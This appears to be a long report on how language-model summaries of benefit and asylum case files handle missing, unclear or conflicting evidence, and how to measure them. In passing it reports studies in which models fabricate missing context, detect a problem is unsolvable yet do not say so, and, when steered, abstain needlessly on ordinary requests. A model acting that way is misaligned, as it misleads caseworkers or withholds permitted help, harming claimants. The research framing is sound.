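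*When Bigger Isn't Better* (2026) found that order made little difference to news summaries, but it measured political balance and how well the summaries kept the people and organisations in the news. *Token Optimization and Context Window Management in Multi-Agent AI Workflows* (2026) found no loss in the middle of prompts of 2,000 to 3,000 tokens, but most case files are far longer.

Position probably matters less for the best current models than it did in 2024, but that is little help to an agency using an older or smaller one. If Open Rights Group is right about GPT-4o, the Home Office uses the same model that Wan and colleagues tested with reordered documents. An agency can easily check its own tool by moving the employer's letter to different places in a test file and seeing whether the summary still mentions May.

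### Short, fluent text favours one reading

Suppose a claim form and an employer's letter give different months, March and May, for when a claimant stopped work. Once the model has written "The claimant stopped work in", adding either month hides the conflict. To keep the conflict, the model would have had to start a different sentence, such as "The claim form and the employer's letter give different dates", and then give both months. That takes more words, so the shorter version has an advantage when the summary of the whole file must fit on one page.

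Summaries can lose hedges in the same way. If the consultant wrote that nerve damage "may" explain the pain, a summary that attributes the pain to nerve damage is shorter and reads better, but it changes the evidence. In an asylum claim, where the official must give some weight even to things that are less than probable, the difference between "may" and "does" can affect the decision.

This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is mostly indirect. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026), a paper on how models describe risk, reviews earlier studies of hedging. In one, Ulmer and colleagues (2025) found that models hedge little because they tend to favour helpfulness and decisiveness over expressing uncertainty. In another, models' stated confidence in their own explanations averaged 94%, however good or bad the explanation was. A model with these habits would probably drop a consultant's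 "may", but neither finding comes from summaries.

Fox and colleagues offer a closer comparison, although clinicians wrote the notes they examined. They checked 53 reference notes from one public collection against transcripts of the consultations and counted 1,030 discrepancies. Missing facts were the most common, followed by plain errors and what they call "hardened uncertainty". In one example, a doctor's "i think you've got a little contusion" became a definite diagnosis in the note. People evidently lose hedges too when they condense a conversation, so an agency shouldn't assume that a staff-written summary would have kept them. A model trained on notes like these could also learn to do the same.

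Evaluators treat lost hedges as a distinct fault. *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (2026) has a checklist for summaries with six questions on certainty, including whether a summary leaves out words such as "may" or "suggests" and whether it presents a hypothesis as an established fact. The questions would need little change for use with case files, but they don't measure how often the fault occurs.

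### Turning absences into text

If a model has trouble with absences because there is nothing to read, the agency can put something there. Before the model summarises the file, staff or ordinary software could add an index of the documents and facts that the decision needs, with an explicit entry for each one that is missing. For the invented file, the entries might look like this:

| Gap | Source of the expectation | Entry in the index |
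|---|---|---|
| Scan report | The consultant's letter cites it | "Scan report: not in file" |
| Five months of medical notes | The period the benefit rules cover | "Doctor's notes: no entries for five months; unknown whether printout is complete" |
| Date work stopped | The rule on when the benefit starts | "Claim form: March. Employer: May" |
| Walking distance | The test for the benefit | "Question asked; answer inaudible" |
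| Care at night | The test for the higher rate | "No question in interview" |

The entries on the missing months and on night care matter most, because no text in the file would lead a model to either topic. The entry on dates also helps, by putting March and May side by side even when the two documents are far apart in the file.

The placeholder experiment by Fu and colleagues supports this approach. It also suggests that gaps should be marked in words, because "missing line" worked better than a blank. In further support, Min and colleagues found that Claude Haiku 4.5 got both halves of 97.8% of the pairs right when the record was explicitly marked as complete or incomplete and the prompt explained the rule. Without the rule, it got 38.0% right. When the model had to infer from the type of source whether the record was complete, it got only about 10% right, with or without the rule. A model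 given a bare printout of a doctor's notes has to make that kind of inference. The agency therefore needs both an explicit entry and an instruction on how to treat it.

None of these experiments used case files. Fu and colleagues tested placeholders on three models from 2025, with the complete original alongside, and the 97.8% figure comes from artificial records and a single small model. Min and colleagues also ran a version with real conference proceedings, where the model had to work out that a list of titles was partial. Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly answered "unknown" for 20% of the partial lists by default, but for only 3% after the prompt explained the rule. This fits the idea that completeness has to be stated, but it also shows that an instruction that helps with tidy examples can make results worse on real documents.

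Placeholders have a more basic limitation, which is that someone has to know where the gap is before they can mark it, as Fox and colleagues point out for clinical notes. Agencies can anticipate more gaps than people checking clinical notes can, because the legal test and the claim form set out much of what a file should contain. But a second hospital that the claimant never named would not appear in any index. When nobody can list everything in advance, a model could suggest what might be missing. *Knowing What's Missing* (2025) describes a method of asking a model several times what information is missing, choosing the most consistent answer and then checking it against the text.

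A wrong entry in the index could do more harm than no entry. If a clerk marks the doctor's notes as complete because the printout looks tidy, a model that follows the index properly will report that the claimant saw no doctor for five months. The clerk should write "complete" only after the surgery has confirmed it.

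## What a summary should say where the file is silent or unclear

Even when an index marks the gaps, the summary's author must still decide how to handle them. For the inaudible answer about walking, the model could leave walking out, guess the answer, report that the answer is inaudible, suggest that the caseworker ask again, or decline to summarise the file. Each option would lead the caseworker to do something different.

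### What each response does to the decision

Leaving a point out keeps the summary short and adds nothing false to it. This is the right way to handle most of what a file lacks, such as the person's shoe size, because it has no bearing on the decision. A caseworker who knows the legal test may also notice without being told that the summary doesn't mention walking. But they have to reopen the file to find out whether the evidence is missing, the model overlooked it, or the model treated it as unimportant.

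People infer likely answers whenever they read a file. If a letter gives a day and a month but no year, and the letters around it all date from 2025, a summary can safely give 2025. Joren and colleagues found that models often guess correctly too. But on a material point, the judgement belongs to the caseworker, and an unmarked inference looks like a report of the evidence.

The model could also offer a labelled inference, as an experienced colleague might: "The claimant may have gone on sick leave in March and left the payroll in May." This reconciles the two dates and gives the caseworker something specific to check with the employer. But if somebody later copies the sentence into a decision letter without the "may", readers could take it as fact. In an asylum claim, a guess by software could also be mistaken for weak evidence, which still counts. An agency that allows labelled inferences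 should keep them in a separate part of the summary, each with the facts behind it.

A gap statement, such as "The answer about walking is inaudible", is accurate regardless of how far the claimant can walk. The caseworker can then choose whether to phone the claimant, listen to the recording or decide on other evidence. Gap statements take up space, though, and a list of them can make an honest claim look poorly supported. For example, a note that the file holds no party membership card might count against an asylum claimant whose party never issued any.

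If two documents conflict, the summary can quote both, which preserves the evidence and lets the official weigh it. But this can make a vague recollection look as reliable as a payroll record, so the summary should also give the source and date of each. Minor discrepancies, such as two spellings of a street name, don't need this treatment.

A proposed question shows the caseworker how to follow up on a gap. Some researchers now train models to ask such questions. *EARS* (2026), a paper on abstention in systems of several models, describes Abstain-R1, a method that rewards a model for abstaining and also asking for the clarification it needs. The objection is that a model that picks the questions partly steers the investigation. The caseworker may ask only what the model suggested, and some inquiries can do harm, such as a letter to a surgery in the country the claimant fled. If the summary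 states the gap alongside the question, the caseworker can think of a better one.

Refusing to summarise makes most sense when half the pages failed to scan or another person's records have got into the file, because any summary would then look more reliable than it could be. The same reasoning supports VA's rule that a claims processor handles any file without service treatment records. But the invented file has plenty of usable evidence, and refusing to summarise it because of five gaps would leave the caseworker without a summary of any of that evidence.

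By default, a summary should include a carefully worded gap statement for each material gap. It should also give both versions where documents conflict, and include a question where somebody could answer it.

### Three different claims about a scan

"No scan was done" is a claim about the claimant's medical history. To support it, the file would need something like a letter from the hospital confirming that nobody ordered a scan.

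"No scan report is in the file" is a claim about the documents. It is true whether the scan never happened, the hospital kept the report, or a clerk lost it. A model can make this claim safely only after processing every page, including the badly digitized ones.

A reader who sees "The scan report cited on page 4 is not in the file" learns that the consultant referred to a report, so one probably exists. "No scan report is in the file" leaves this out and could be false, because the file might hold a report on an older scan of a different injury.

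If a model writes "No scan was done" because the scan report is missing, it contradicts the only document that mentions a scan, and the caseworker might give the consultant's diagnosis less weight. If it writes only that the file has no scan report, the caseworker won't know whether there is one to ask for. A caseworker who knows that a particular report is missing will write to the hospital for it.

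The same mistake can happen with any missing record. "The notes have no entries" becomes "the claimant had no appointments", which becomes "the claimant had no symptoms". Each step sounds like a paraphrase but needs its own evidence.

### From the legal test to the sentence

A model that reads the file from beginning to end and writes down what seems important will tend to miss whatever the file doesn't mention. The agency can avoid this by starting from the legal test:

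1. List the elements of the test as questions, each with the period it covers. For the invented benefit, the list would include when the claimant stopped work, what medical evidence supports the injury, how the condition developed over the period, how far the claimant can walk and whether they need care at night.
2. Search the file for each question separately. Record every relevant passage and which documents the search covered.
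3. Put the result in one of four classes: found, not found, unclear or in conflict.
4. Write the sentence that matches the class.

The classes need definitions tight enough that two people would usually agree on them:

| Class | When it applies | What the sentence should contain |
|---|---|---|
| Found | At least one clear passage answers the question and no other passage contradicts it | The answer and its source |
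| Not found | No passage answers the question | What is missing, where the model looked, and whether anybody asked |
| Unclear | A passage addresses the question, but its meaning is uncertain or part of it is unreadable | The passage and the reason it is unclear |
| In conflict | Clear passages give answers that don't agree | Each answer with its source, and any explanation in the file |

Some questions need more than one class. The doctor's notes cover the claimant's condition for all but five months of the period, so the model should classify those months separately. Otherwise it could mark the whole period "found" because most of it has entries. The model should also split the medical evidence for the injury, because the file contains the consultant's letter but not the scan report.

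Here is the procedure applied to all five gaps. The bad sentences are subtler than outright inventions, and a hurried checker might pass several of them:

| Gap | Class | Bad sentence | Good sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scan report | Not found | "No scan was done." | "The scan report cited in the consultant's letter (page 4) is not in the file." |
| Five months of notes | Not found for those months | "The claimant had no treatment for five months." | "The doctor's notes have no entries for five months. The file does not show whether the printout is complete." |
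| Date work stopped | In conflict | "The claimant stopped work in the spring." | "The claim form gives March and the employer's letter gives May. No document explains the difference." |
| Walking distance | Unclear | "The claimant did not say how far they can walk." | "The interviewer asked how far the claimant can walk. The answer is inaudible." |
| Care at night | Not found | "The claimant reported no care needs at night." | "The interviewer did not ask about care at night, and no other document mentions it." |

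"The claimant stopped work in the spring" is true on either date, but it hides a difference worth two months of benefit. "The claimant reported no care needs at night" is also literally true, since the claimant reported nothing about nights, but almost anyone would read it as a denial. Checking only for contradictions with the file would catch neither problem.

The sentence about walking makes a fault in the record look like the claimant's. A caseworker might take it as evasion, which in an asylum claim could damage the claimant's general credibility.

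The procedure can fail when the search misses a passage. If the model overlooks the employer's letter, the summary marks the date work stopped as "found", with March as the answer, and nobody looks further. If the model overlooks a scan report, the summary will wrongly list it as missing. That wastes time, but someone will then look for the report and may find it.

### Abstaining from one statement at a time

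Abstention means declining to state a finding because the file doesn't settle it. In a summary, abstention applies most naturally to single statements. For example, the model can confidently report the consultant's diagnosis, the employer's name and the claimant's job, and abstain only on how far the claimant can walk.

A confidence threshold for whole summaries would work badly. Suppose a summary has 40 statements, each with a 99% chance of being right, and that the errors are independent. The chance that all 40 are right is 0.99⁴⁰, or about 67%. An agency that required 90% confidence in the whole summary would have to reject it, even though each statement is very reliable.

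Researchers' definitions of abstention allow partial answers but vary with the kind of gap. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) instructs an automatic judge to accept a response to an ambiguous question as proper abstention if the model recognises that there are several readings and acknowledges the uncertainty. When information is missing, the model has to indicate that it can't completely fulfil the request. A single answer with no disclaimer fails. The good sentences about the employer's letter and the inaudible answer would probably pass, but a bare "unknown" gives a caseworker much less information.

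### A threshold for stating a point

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a scoring rule for deciding how sure a model should be before it states something. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is a confidence level between 0 and 1 that the test-setter announces in advance.

Suppose the model has a probability p of being right. If it answers, its expected score is

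p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t).

Answering beats abstaining when the expected score, p − (1 − p)t/(1 − t), is more than zero. Multiplying by (1 − t) gives p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t. The model should therefore state the point only if its confidence, p, exceeds t.

With t = 0.9, the model loses 0.9/0.1 = 9 points for a wrong statement. At 80% confidence, the expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1, so the model should abstain. At 95%, it is 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5, so the model should state the point. At exactly 90%, the expected score is zero. If a test instead gives no points for either a wrong answer or an abstention, even a wild guess is worth making.

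*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses the same rule on a different scale. A right answer earns 1 − t and a wrong one loses t, so the expected score for answering is p − t. The paper also notes the rule's main limitation, which is that an incentive doesn't give a model an accurate estimate of its own chance of being right. A model that is 95% confident but right 70% of the time will make far too many mistakes even when it follows the rule.

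Models also differ in how they respond to a stated confidence threshold. In an experiment in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), researchers gave models 1,000 multiple-choice questions and told them to abstain below a given level of confidence. A prompt they used for GPT-4o and two other models hardly worked on Google's Gemma 3 27B, which abstained less than 5% of the time until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers then tried 20 prompts, and 13 got Gemma to abstain on more than 80% of questions at a threshold of 100%. An agency that changes its model should therefore retest its instruction.

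For a case file, it matters whether the model is estimating the probability that a claim is true or the probability that a document makes the claim. The model might put the chance that the claimant stopped work in March at 60%, and the chance that the claim form gives March at 99%. With a threshold of t = 0.9, "The claim form gives March" passes, but "The claimant stopped work in March" does not. Attributing a statement to its source lets the model report weak or disputed evidence accurately without judging whether it is true. This suits asylum law, where the official has to consider such evidence anyway.

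A statement that something is missing from the file must also meet the confidence threshold. If a model is only 85% confident that the file contains no scan report, the summary shouldn't say that there isn't one. It can still say that a search of the readable pages didn't find one, and list the pages that the model couldn't read.

### Errors for and against the claimant

The scoring rule treats all wrong statements alike, but an agency may not want to. In an asylum claim, a wrong statement against the claimant could contribute to sending someone back to persecution. In a benefits claim, it could leave a disabled person without income. A wrong statement in the claimant's favour could lead the agency to pay money it does not owe, which is also a harm but usually easier to put right.

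If a correct statement earns 1 point, a wrong one loses L points and no answer scores 0, answering is worthwhile when the probability of being correct is greater than L/(1 + L). Suppose an agency sets the penalty at 19 points for an error against the claimant and 4 for an error in their favour. The thresholds are then 95% and 80%. A model that was 90% sure of its reading of a smudged handwritten note could report "walks half a mile without pain", which would count against the claimant, only as a possible reading. It could state "cannot walk to the corner shop", which would count in their favour, outright.

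These numbers don't account for what happens after the summary. In Canada's system for veterans, an official can approve a claim based on the summary but has to read the entire file before refusing one. Suppose officials who read the file catch 80% of errors against the claimant, and nobody catches errors in the claimant's favour. The expected harm from an adverse error falls from 19 to 3.8, which gives a threshold of 79%, almost the same as the 80% for a favourable error. So an agency can't choose sensible thresholds without knowing how its officials use the summary.

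Using different thresholds for the two sides is also difficult because it isn't always clear which side a statement helps. That the claimant lives with a sister may suggest a need for care, or that someone already provides it. Different thresholds also make the summary lean in the claimant's favour, and a caseworker who learns of this may start to discount everything favourable in it. For most statements, it is better to use one high threshold for both sides and attribute each statement carefully. The agency can then apply the benefit of the doubt openly, at the point where the law provides for it.

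Abstaining can also harm the claimant, although the rule scores it as zero. If the claimant has the burden of proof, withholding a true statement in their favour could lose them the benefit. Suppose abstaining scores −0.5 points in such a case. The model should then answer when p − (1 − p)L > −0.5, and with L = 9 the threshold drops from 90% to 85%. A gap statement that prompts a phone call may harm the claimant much less than saying nothing.

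According to *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, penalties based on real-world harm are impractical for a general test because the right penalty depends on the problem, the application and the users. An agency has one application and a known set of users, so it is better placed to choose a penalty. The choice is a policy decision about who should bear the risk of error, so the agency should make it, rather than the model's developer, and put it in writing.

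### How well models abstain

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 questions from 20 datasets. Some questions had good answers, but the models should have abstained on the others for one of six reasons: nobody knows the answer, the question assumes something false, the answer may have changed since the model's training, the answer depends on personal taste, the user's intention is unclear, or the supplied context lacks a necessary detail.

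Missing context is the closest of these to a gap in a case file. One of the paper's examples is a question about how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, with the dog's weight left out. Kirichenko and colleagues made more such questions by taking maths and science problems and deleting everything before the final question.

The main measure was recall, which is how often a model abstained when a question called for it. Recall ranged from almost perfect on one set of questions with no known answer to almost zero on MediQ, a medical dataset. GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 32B did best on average. Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters differed very little. A small model judged the responses and was right on 88% of a hand-checked sample, so slight differences between models may not mean much.

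In the same study, two models trained to reason step by step solved more problems than the models they were built from, but abstained 24% less on average. They sometimes made up the missing context, and their written reasoning often expressed doubt that was missing from the final answer. Letting one of them reason for longer, up to 4,096 tokens, raised its accuracy, but its abstention stayed flat on one maths dataset and got worse on another.

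Training may be part of the cause. Kirichenko and colleagues tested the Tülu 3 family of models at successive stages of training and found that abstention improved in most situations but got worse when context was missing. They suggest that the training data contained few examples of missing context. They also found that a prompt describing when to abstain helped both ordinary and reasoning models, without much increase in needless abstention. An agency can easily add such a prompt, though the researchers doubt that it fixes the underlying weakness.

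These models are from early 2025 or before, but later papers describe similar problems. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models detect internally that a problem has no solution but still fail to say so. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) found that leading models answered solvable questions well but abstained poorly when information was missing. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs, improved both detection and abstention in two open models, but they still detected missing information more often than they abstained. A file-summary tool could therefore record its class for each legal element before writing any prose, so that software can check whether every "not found" has a matching gap statement.

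Most of these questions are also more obviously unanswerable than a question about a gap in a file would be. Deleting all the context from a maths problem leaves very little to work with, whereas the invented file lacks one report among hundreds of pages. *Load-Bearing Context* (2026) comes closer to the file example, using language puzzles that become unsolvable when a single example is removed.

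The most encouraging recent result comes from *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which gave models a reward of 1 for success, 0 for an error and an intermediate reward for a safe fallback, such as answering "I don't know". If the fallback earns 0.8, an attempt has a higher expected reward only when its chance of success is above 80%, which is the threshold rule again. On problems from AIME, an American maths competition, the most cautious model cut the error rate from 79.1% to 8.9%, and its success rate was only 3.1 percentage points lower than that of a model trained on success alone.

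Standard training methods with the same rewards sometimes produced a model that always abstained, so Arora and colleagues had to change the quantity that training maximises. Their result concerns problems that were too hard for the model, whereas no amount of skill can recover an inaudible answer missing from a case file. It still shows that a model can learn to abstain much more while keeping most of its correct answers.

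### The case against too many warnings

A tool that abstains too readily can take up more time than it saves. Suppose it reports the five material gaps in the invented file along with 20 trivial ones, and the caseworker spends three minutes on each. Checking all 25 would take 75 minutes, more than three times the 23 minutes per transcript that the Home Office's tool saved on average. Caseworkers would probably start skipping the warnings, including the five that matter.

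Claimants can lose out too. Inquiries delay payment, and someone with no income may prefer a quick decision on imperfect evidence. A long list of missing documents can also make a file look suspicious even when the law, such as paragraph 339L of the UK's Immigration Rules, may not require any of them.

There is some evidence that general pressure to abstain makes a model abstain needlessly. *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* (2026) describes steering, a technique that adds a fixed pattern to a model's internal activity while it runs. Steering raised the abstention rate from 0–44% to 88–98% on three sets of 50 questions that called for abstention, but it also raised the rate from 8–14% to 64–90% on 50 ordinary conversational openers. A steered Llama model replied to the greeting "Hey man, what's up?" by saying that there was no prior conversation or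 context. Min and colleagues found a milder version of the problem when they told Qwen to answer "unknown" by default.

Those who want more warnings can reply that an unnecessary warning takes a few minutes, whereas a hidden gap may lead to a wrongful refusal that takes months to appeal. This is a good argument for reporting every gap in a material element, but not for reporting every blank field, because caseworkers have limited attention and trivial warnings use it up.

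Tying warnings to the legal test removes most of the trivial ones. The summary can then list the gaps that could change the outcome at the top, in one line each, and keep the full record of what the model searched for on a separate page. Each agency has to find out from its own staff how many warnings caseworkers will read.

### Developers' published guidelines

An agency may find that the developer's rules for a model only partly address gaps in a file. OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company's models should behave. The October 2025 version tells them not to lie by omission, which it defines as deliberately withholding information that would "materially change the user's understanding of the truth" (OpenAI, 2025). A summary that hid the employer's date would come close to this, although a model that overlooks a letter hasn't deliberately withheld anything.

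The same version said that a model missing information should weigh the harm of a wrong assumption against the inconvenience of asking the user. If a user asks about colleges in Rochester, the model should assume the city in New York, answer, and mention the assumption. It should be more careful when a wrong guess could have serious or irreversible effects. The document also said that, to avoid giving too many warnings, a model should summarise the main side effects of its advice or actions when they are extensive, and offer a fuller account on request.

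Some of this advice suits a chatbot better than a case file. OpenAI told models to try to fill gaps from context or trusted outside sources, including the web, before asking the user. In a summary of a claim, that could add information from outside the file that the claimant has had no chance to answer. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's guidance also let explicit instructions from a developer or user override the rule against misleading people, so a model may comply if an agency demands one page with no caveats.

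OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need judgement in situations their instructions don't address, and organises the guidance around five values. One is honesty and transparency, which covers what the model knows, does and is uncertain about, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, judges the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. Under the new version, the model should cover every reading of an ambiguous request if possible, and seek clarification if needed. Mowshowitz criticises many of the new examples for having obvious answers, which leaves models and readers with little guidance on hard cases.

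Anthropic's equivalent document for its Claude models is a constitution. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's rules of action, and thinks the new Spec has widened the difference. An agency can more easily turn a rule into a pass-or-fail test, but good character, if training really produces it, could help with gaps that no rule covers. The agency still has to give the model the elements of the benefit it administers, because neither document could contain them.

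Published guidelines also describe what the developer wants, which may differ from what the model does. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) notes that OpenAI acknowledges its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". OpenAI reports overall scores in the mid-to-high 80s for its later GPT-5 models in its tests of compliance with the Spec. Those scores combine many kinds of behaviour, so an agency can't tell from them how often a model would ignore a gap in a case file.

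### Who decides what is material

The whole procedure depends on the list of elements. If night care isn't on the list, the model won't search for it, and the summary won't mention that nobody asked about it. Either the agency writes the list in advance, or the model decides what matters for each file.

The case for an agency checklist is that materiality is a legal question. The legislature and the courts set the test, and the agency's lawyers can put it in writing. Whichever model the agency uses will then search every claimant's file for the same information. A checklist also shows when a relevant question was never asked. The agency can publish the checklist so that claimants' representatives can object to anything it leaves out.

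But a checklist can't foresee everything. Suppose a line in the interview shows that the claimant's brother filled in the claim form from memory. Who filled in the form isn't a legal element of any benefit, but it directly affects whether to believe March or May. Asylum claims are even harder to cover with a checklist, because what matters depends so much on the particular story. An official who considered only the items on a fixed list might miss material evidence.

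A capable model could detect both the line about the brother and the doubt it casts on the March date. The risk in letting the model determine what is material is that nobody sees what it leaves out. The results may also differ between two similar files, or after the developer updates the model.

It is probably best to let the model add to the agency's checklist but not remove anything from it. The model would report on every element the agency listed, then put anything else that might matter under a separate heading and explain why. If an element seems irrelevant, for example because the claimant hasn't asked for the higher rate, the model should still report what it found and let the caseworker decide whether to dismiss it. The claimant may not have asked because nobody told them that needs at night count.

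For asylum claims, the agency could build part of the checklist from the conditions of paragraph 339L, including whether the claimant has explained why each missing document is absent. The agency would need separate versions for claims lodged before and after 28 June 2022, because the standard of proof changed. The rest of the checklist would have to stay fairly open, with more room for the model's additions.

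The agency can use the additions to improve the list. If the model keeps noting that a relative filled in the form, the agency can make this a standard question at interview. But the agency also has an interest in keeping the list short, since every extra element can mean more inquiries and slower decisions. That is a reason to have claimants' advisers and appeal judges comment on the list before the agency adopts it. If night care is still missing, an appeal tribunal can at least see that the agency left it out, which would be much harder to establish if a model had silently left it out.

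## Measuring support and completeness

An agency can measure three properties of a summary: how much of the summary is backed by the file (support), how much of the file's material content the summary includes (completeness), and how many of the file's gaps the summary reports. Most published tests measure support. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), a review of medical tests, makes this point and adds that omissions are the more common and more dangerous failure in medicine.

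### Scoring support

To score support, a program splits the summary into single claims. "The claimant, a warehouse worker, hurt their back in January" contains three: the job, the injury and the month. The program then checks each claim against the file, and the support score is the share of claims the file supports.

There are three main ways to check a claim. An entailment checker is a model trained to judge whether one text follows from another. It reads a passage of the file and the claim, then estimates the probability that the passage implies the claim. A question-answering checker turns the claim into a question, such as "When did the claimant stop work?", answers it once from the summary and once from the file, and compares the answers. An agency can also give a general language model the file and the claim and ask whether the file supports the claim. Researchers call this using a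 model as a judge.

These methods can all miss a conflict between documents. Suppose the summary and the claim form say that the claimant stopped work in March, but the employer's letter gives a different date. An entailment checker that looks for the best-matching passage will find the claim form and accept the summary's statement. A question-answering checker will accept or reject it depending on which document it takes its answer from. A judge that reads the whole file may detect the conflict but can still accept the statement, because its task is only to check whether anything in the file supports March.

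The early tools each relied on one method. FactCC (2020) and SummaC (2022) used entailment, and QAFactEval (2022) used questions and answers. FActScore (2023) split biographies into "atomic facts", which are short single statements, and checked each against outside evidence. AlignScore (2023) trained one model to score how well any two texts agree. MiniCheck (2024) showed that a small model trained on made-up examples could match GPT-4 at this task.

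Current practice combines FActScore's splitting of text into claims with a model as judge. *Robust Summarization of Doctor-Patient Conversations* (2026), an entry paper, describes this approach in a 2026 contest for systems that summarise doctors' consultations. The organisers split each note into atomic claims, used Google's Gemma 4 31B to verify them, and scored coverage separately from faithfulness.

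### How well checkers agree with people

The standard test of checkers is LLM-AggreFact, a collection of 11 datasets in which people have marked claims as supported or unsupported by a document. Its measure is balanced accuracy, which *HalluGuard* (2025) defines as

½ × (TP/(TP + FN) + TN/(TN + FP)).

TP is the number of supported claims that the checker accepts, and FN is the number it wrongly rejects. TN is the number of unsupported claims that it rejects, and FP is the number it wrongly accepts. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of supported claims accepted and the share of unsupported claims rejected. Ordinary accuracy would be misleading because most claims are supported. In the largest dataset, a checker that accepted everything would have an accuracy of 92% but a balanced accuracy of 50%.

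The best published result is now 79.51%. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) reports it for a system that puts questions to three commercial models and counts a contradiction only if two of them agree. The best single model, nimble-v4-max, scores 79.45%, and the difference is not statistically significant. Hobbs and Hinson founded the company that sells GauntletScore, but they have released its predictions so that others can check the score. Progress on this test has been slow, since *HalluGuard* reported in October 2025 that the 7-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck already scored 77.4%.

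Averaged over the datasets, GauntletScore accepts 81.9% of supported claims and rejects 77.2% of unsupported ones. It does worse on long news articles with summaries of several sentences that are mostly right but get one detail wrong. This is the material most like a case summary, and GauntletScore caught only 33 of its 57 unsupported claims, which was still the best result on the leaderboard.

These errors distort the support score. Let p be the true share of supported claims, k the share of supported claims that the checker accepts, and c the share of unsupported claims that it rejects. The score it reports will then average

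m = pk + (1 − p)(1 − c).

For summaries with a true support score of 0.90, GauntletScore's average rates give a measured score of 0.90 × 0.819 + 0.10 × 0.228, or about 0.76. One of its three component models is more lenient (k = 0.891, c = 0.666) and would give about 0.84 if used alone. An agency that has measured k and c on its own files can estimate the true score p from the measured score m with p = (m + c − 1)/(k + c − 1). This correction gives a better average but can't identify the bad claims. In a summary with nine good claims and one bad one, GauntletScore's rates imply that about two out of three rejected claims would be good.

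The checkers may be somewhat better than these figures suggest, because the human labels contain errors. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash judge news summaries from two older datasets. The models matched the original labels 86% to 89% of the time. Two people then re-examined cases where a model's judgment differed from the label. When both models had contradicted the label, the reviewers sided with the models in 71% of cases in one dataset and 87% in the other. The reviewers had seen the models' reasons, which may have swayed them, and they agreed with each other only 83% to 88% of the time.

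By the usual definition, one unsupported sentence makes a summary unfaithful. In *Averaging Bias*, Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) tested whether people apply that rule when they give a summary a single overall label. They had five models judge each sentence in four datasets, then compared the human label with both the lowest sentence score and the average. On two datasets the human labels followed the average more closely for all five models, and on the other two for three of the five. The researchers also reviewed summaries that people had called faithful although all five models had rejected the same sentence. Depending on the dataset, 50% to 89% of those sentences were unsupported. If an agency asks its staff for one overall verdict, a summary with nine supported sentences and an invented answer about night care may well pass, so the agency should have staff mark each claim separately.

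A checker's results on news may not carry over to specialised files. In *FISCAL* (2025), a study of financial documents, MiniCheck-7B judged only 72% of claims correctly, but reached 87% after retraining on financial examples. Checkers can also disagree widely. *Reliability Gated Multi-Teacher Distillation for Low Resource Abstractive Summarization* (2026) used two models to look for invented content in the same 1,000 summaries. GPT-5.2 found it in none of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 found it in 25.5%. A support score means little unless the agency says which checker produced it and how well that checker performed on similar files.

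### One summary, three scores

Even a perfect checker would measure only one of the three properties. Suppose the file on the invented disability claim contains 12 material facts and the five gaps, and a summary makes ten claims. Nine are right, including one that the scan report is missing and one that the two documents give different dates for when the claimant stopped work. The tenth, "The claimant needs no care at night", has no basis in the file. The summary includes eight of the 12 material facts and omits three of the five gaps: the five missing months, the inaudible answer and the fact that nobody asked about nights.

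A developer who sees the support score of 0.90 could improve it by deleting the invented claim or replacing that claim with "The interviewer did not ask about care at night."

| Score | Original summary | Invented claim deleted | Invented claim replaced by a gap statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support | 9/10 = 0.90 | 9/9 = 1.00 | 10/10 = 1.00 |
| Completeness | 8/12 = 0.67 | 8/12 = 0.67 | 8/12 = 0.67 |
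| Gaps reported | 2/5 = 0.40 | 2/5 = 0.40 | 3/5 = 0.60 |

Deleting the claim gives the summary a perfect support score, although it still leaves out four material facts and three gaps. The deletion improves the summary because the caseworker no longer reads a false statement about nights, but they still don't learn that someone needs to ask. Only the gap score distinguishes the shorter summary from the one that would prompt a phone call.

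In practice, the gap statement might even score worse on support. No passage in the transcript states that nobody asked about nights, so an entailment checker may find nothing that implies the statement and reject it. The accurate statement would then lower the summary's support score as much as the invented one did. An agency that uses such a checker should exclude gap statements from the support score and check them separately.

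Choosing between models on support alone also favours the one that writes least. A summary that said only "The claimant has applied for a disability benefit" would score 1.00 on support and at most 0.08 on completeness. *TrueBrief* (2026), a study of summaries by small models, found that faithfulness scores fell as summaries got longer because longer summaries, though more useful, offer more chances for invention.

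Averaging the three scores wouldn't solve this. The average for the original summary is 0.66, and deleting the bad claim raises it to 0.69, as if the summary had become slightly more informative. An average also treats all omissions alike, so leaving out the claimant's job would lower the score as much as leaving out the consultant's diagnosis. The review of medical tests cites work by Ismail and colleagues in which models covered low-stakes items well but often left out critical ones, such as when to seek emergency care. The review concludes that a safety-critical omission should cap the whole score, however many minor items the summary includes. The agency could likewise cap the score of any case-file summary at a low value if it leaves out evidence on an element of the legal test.

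### Scoring completeness with a checklist

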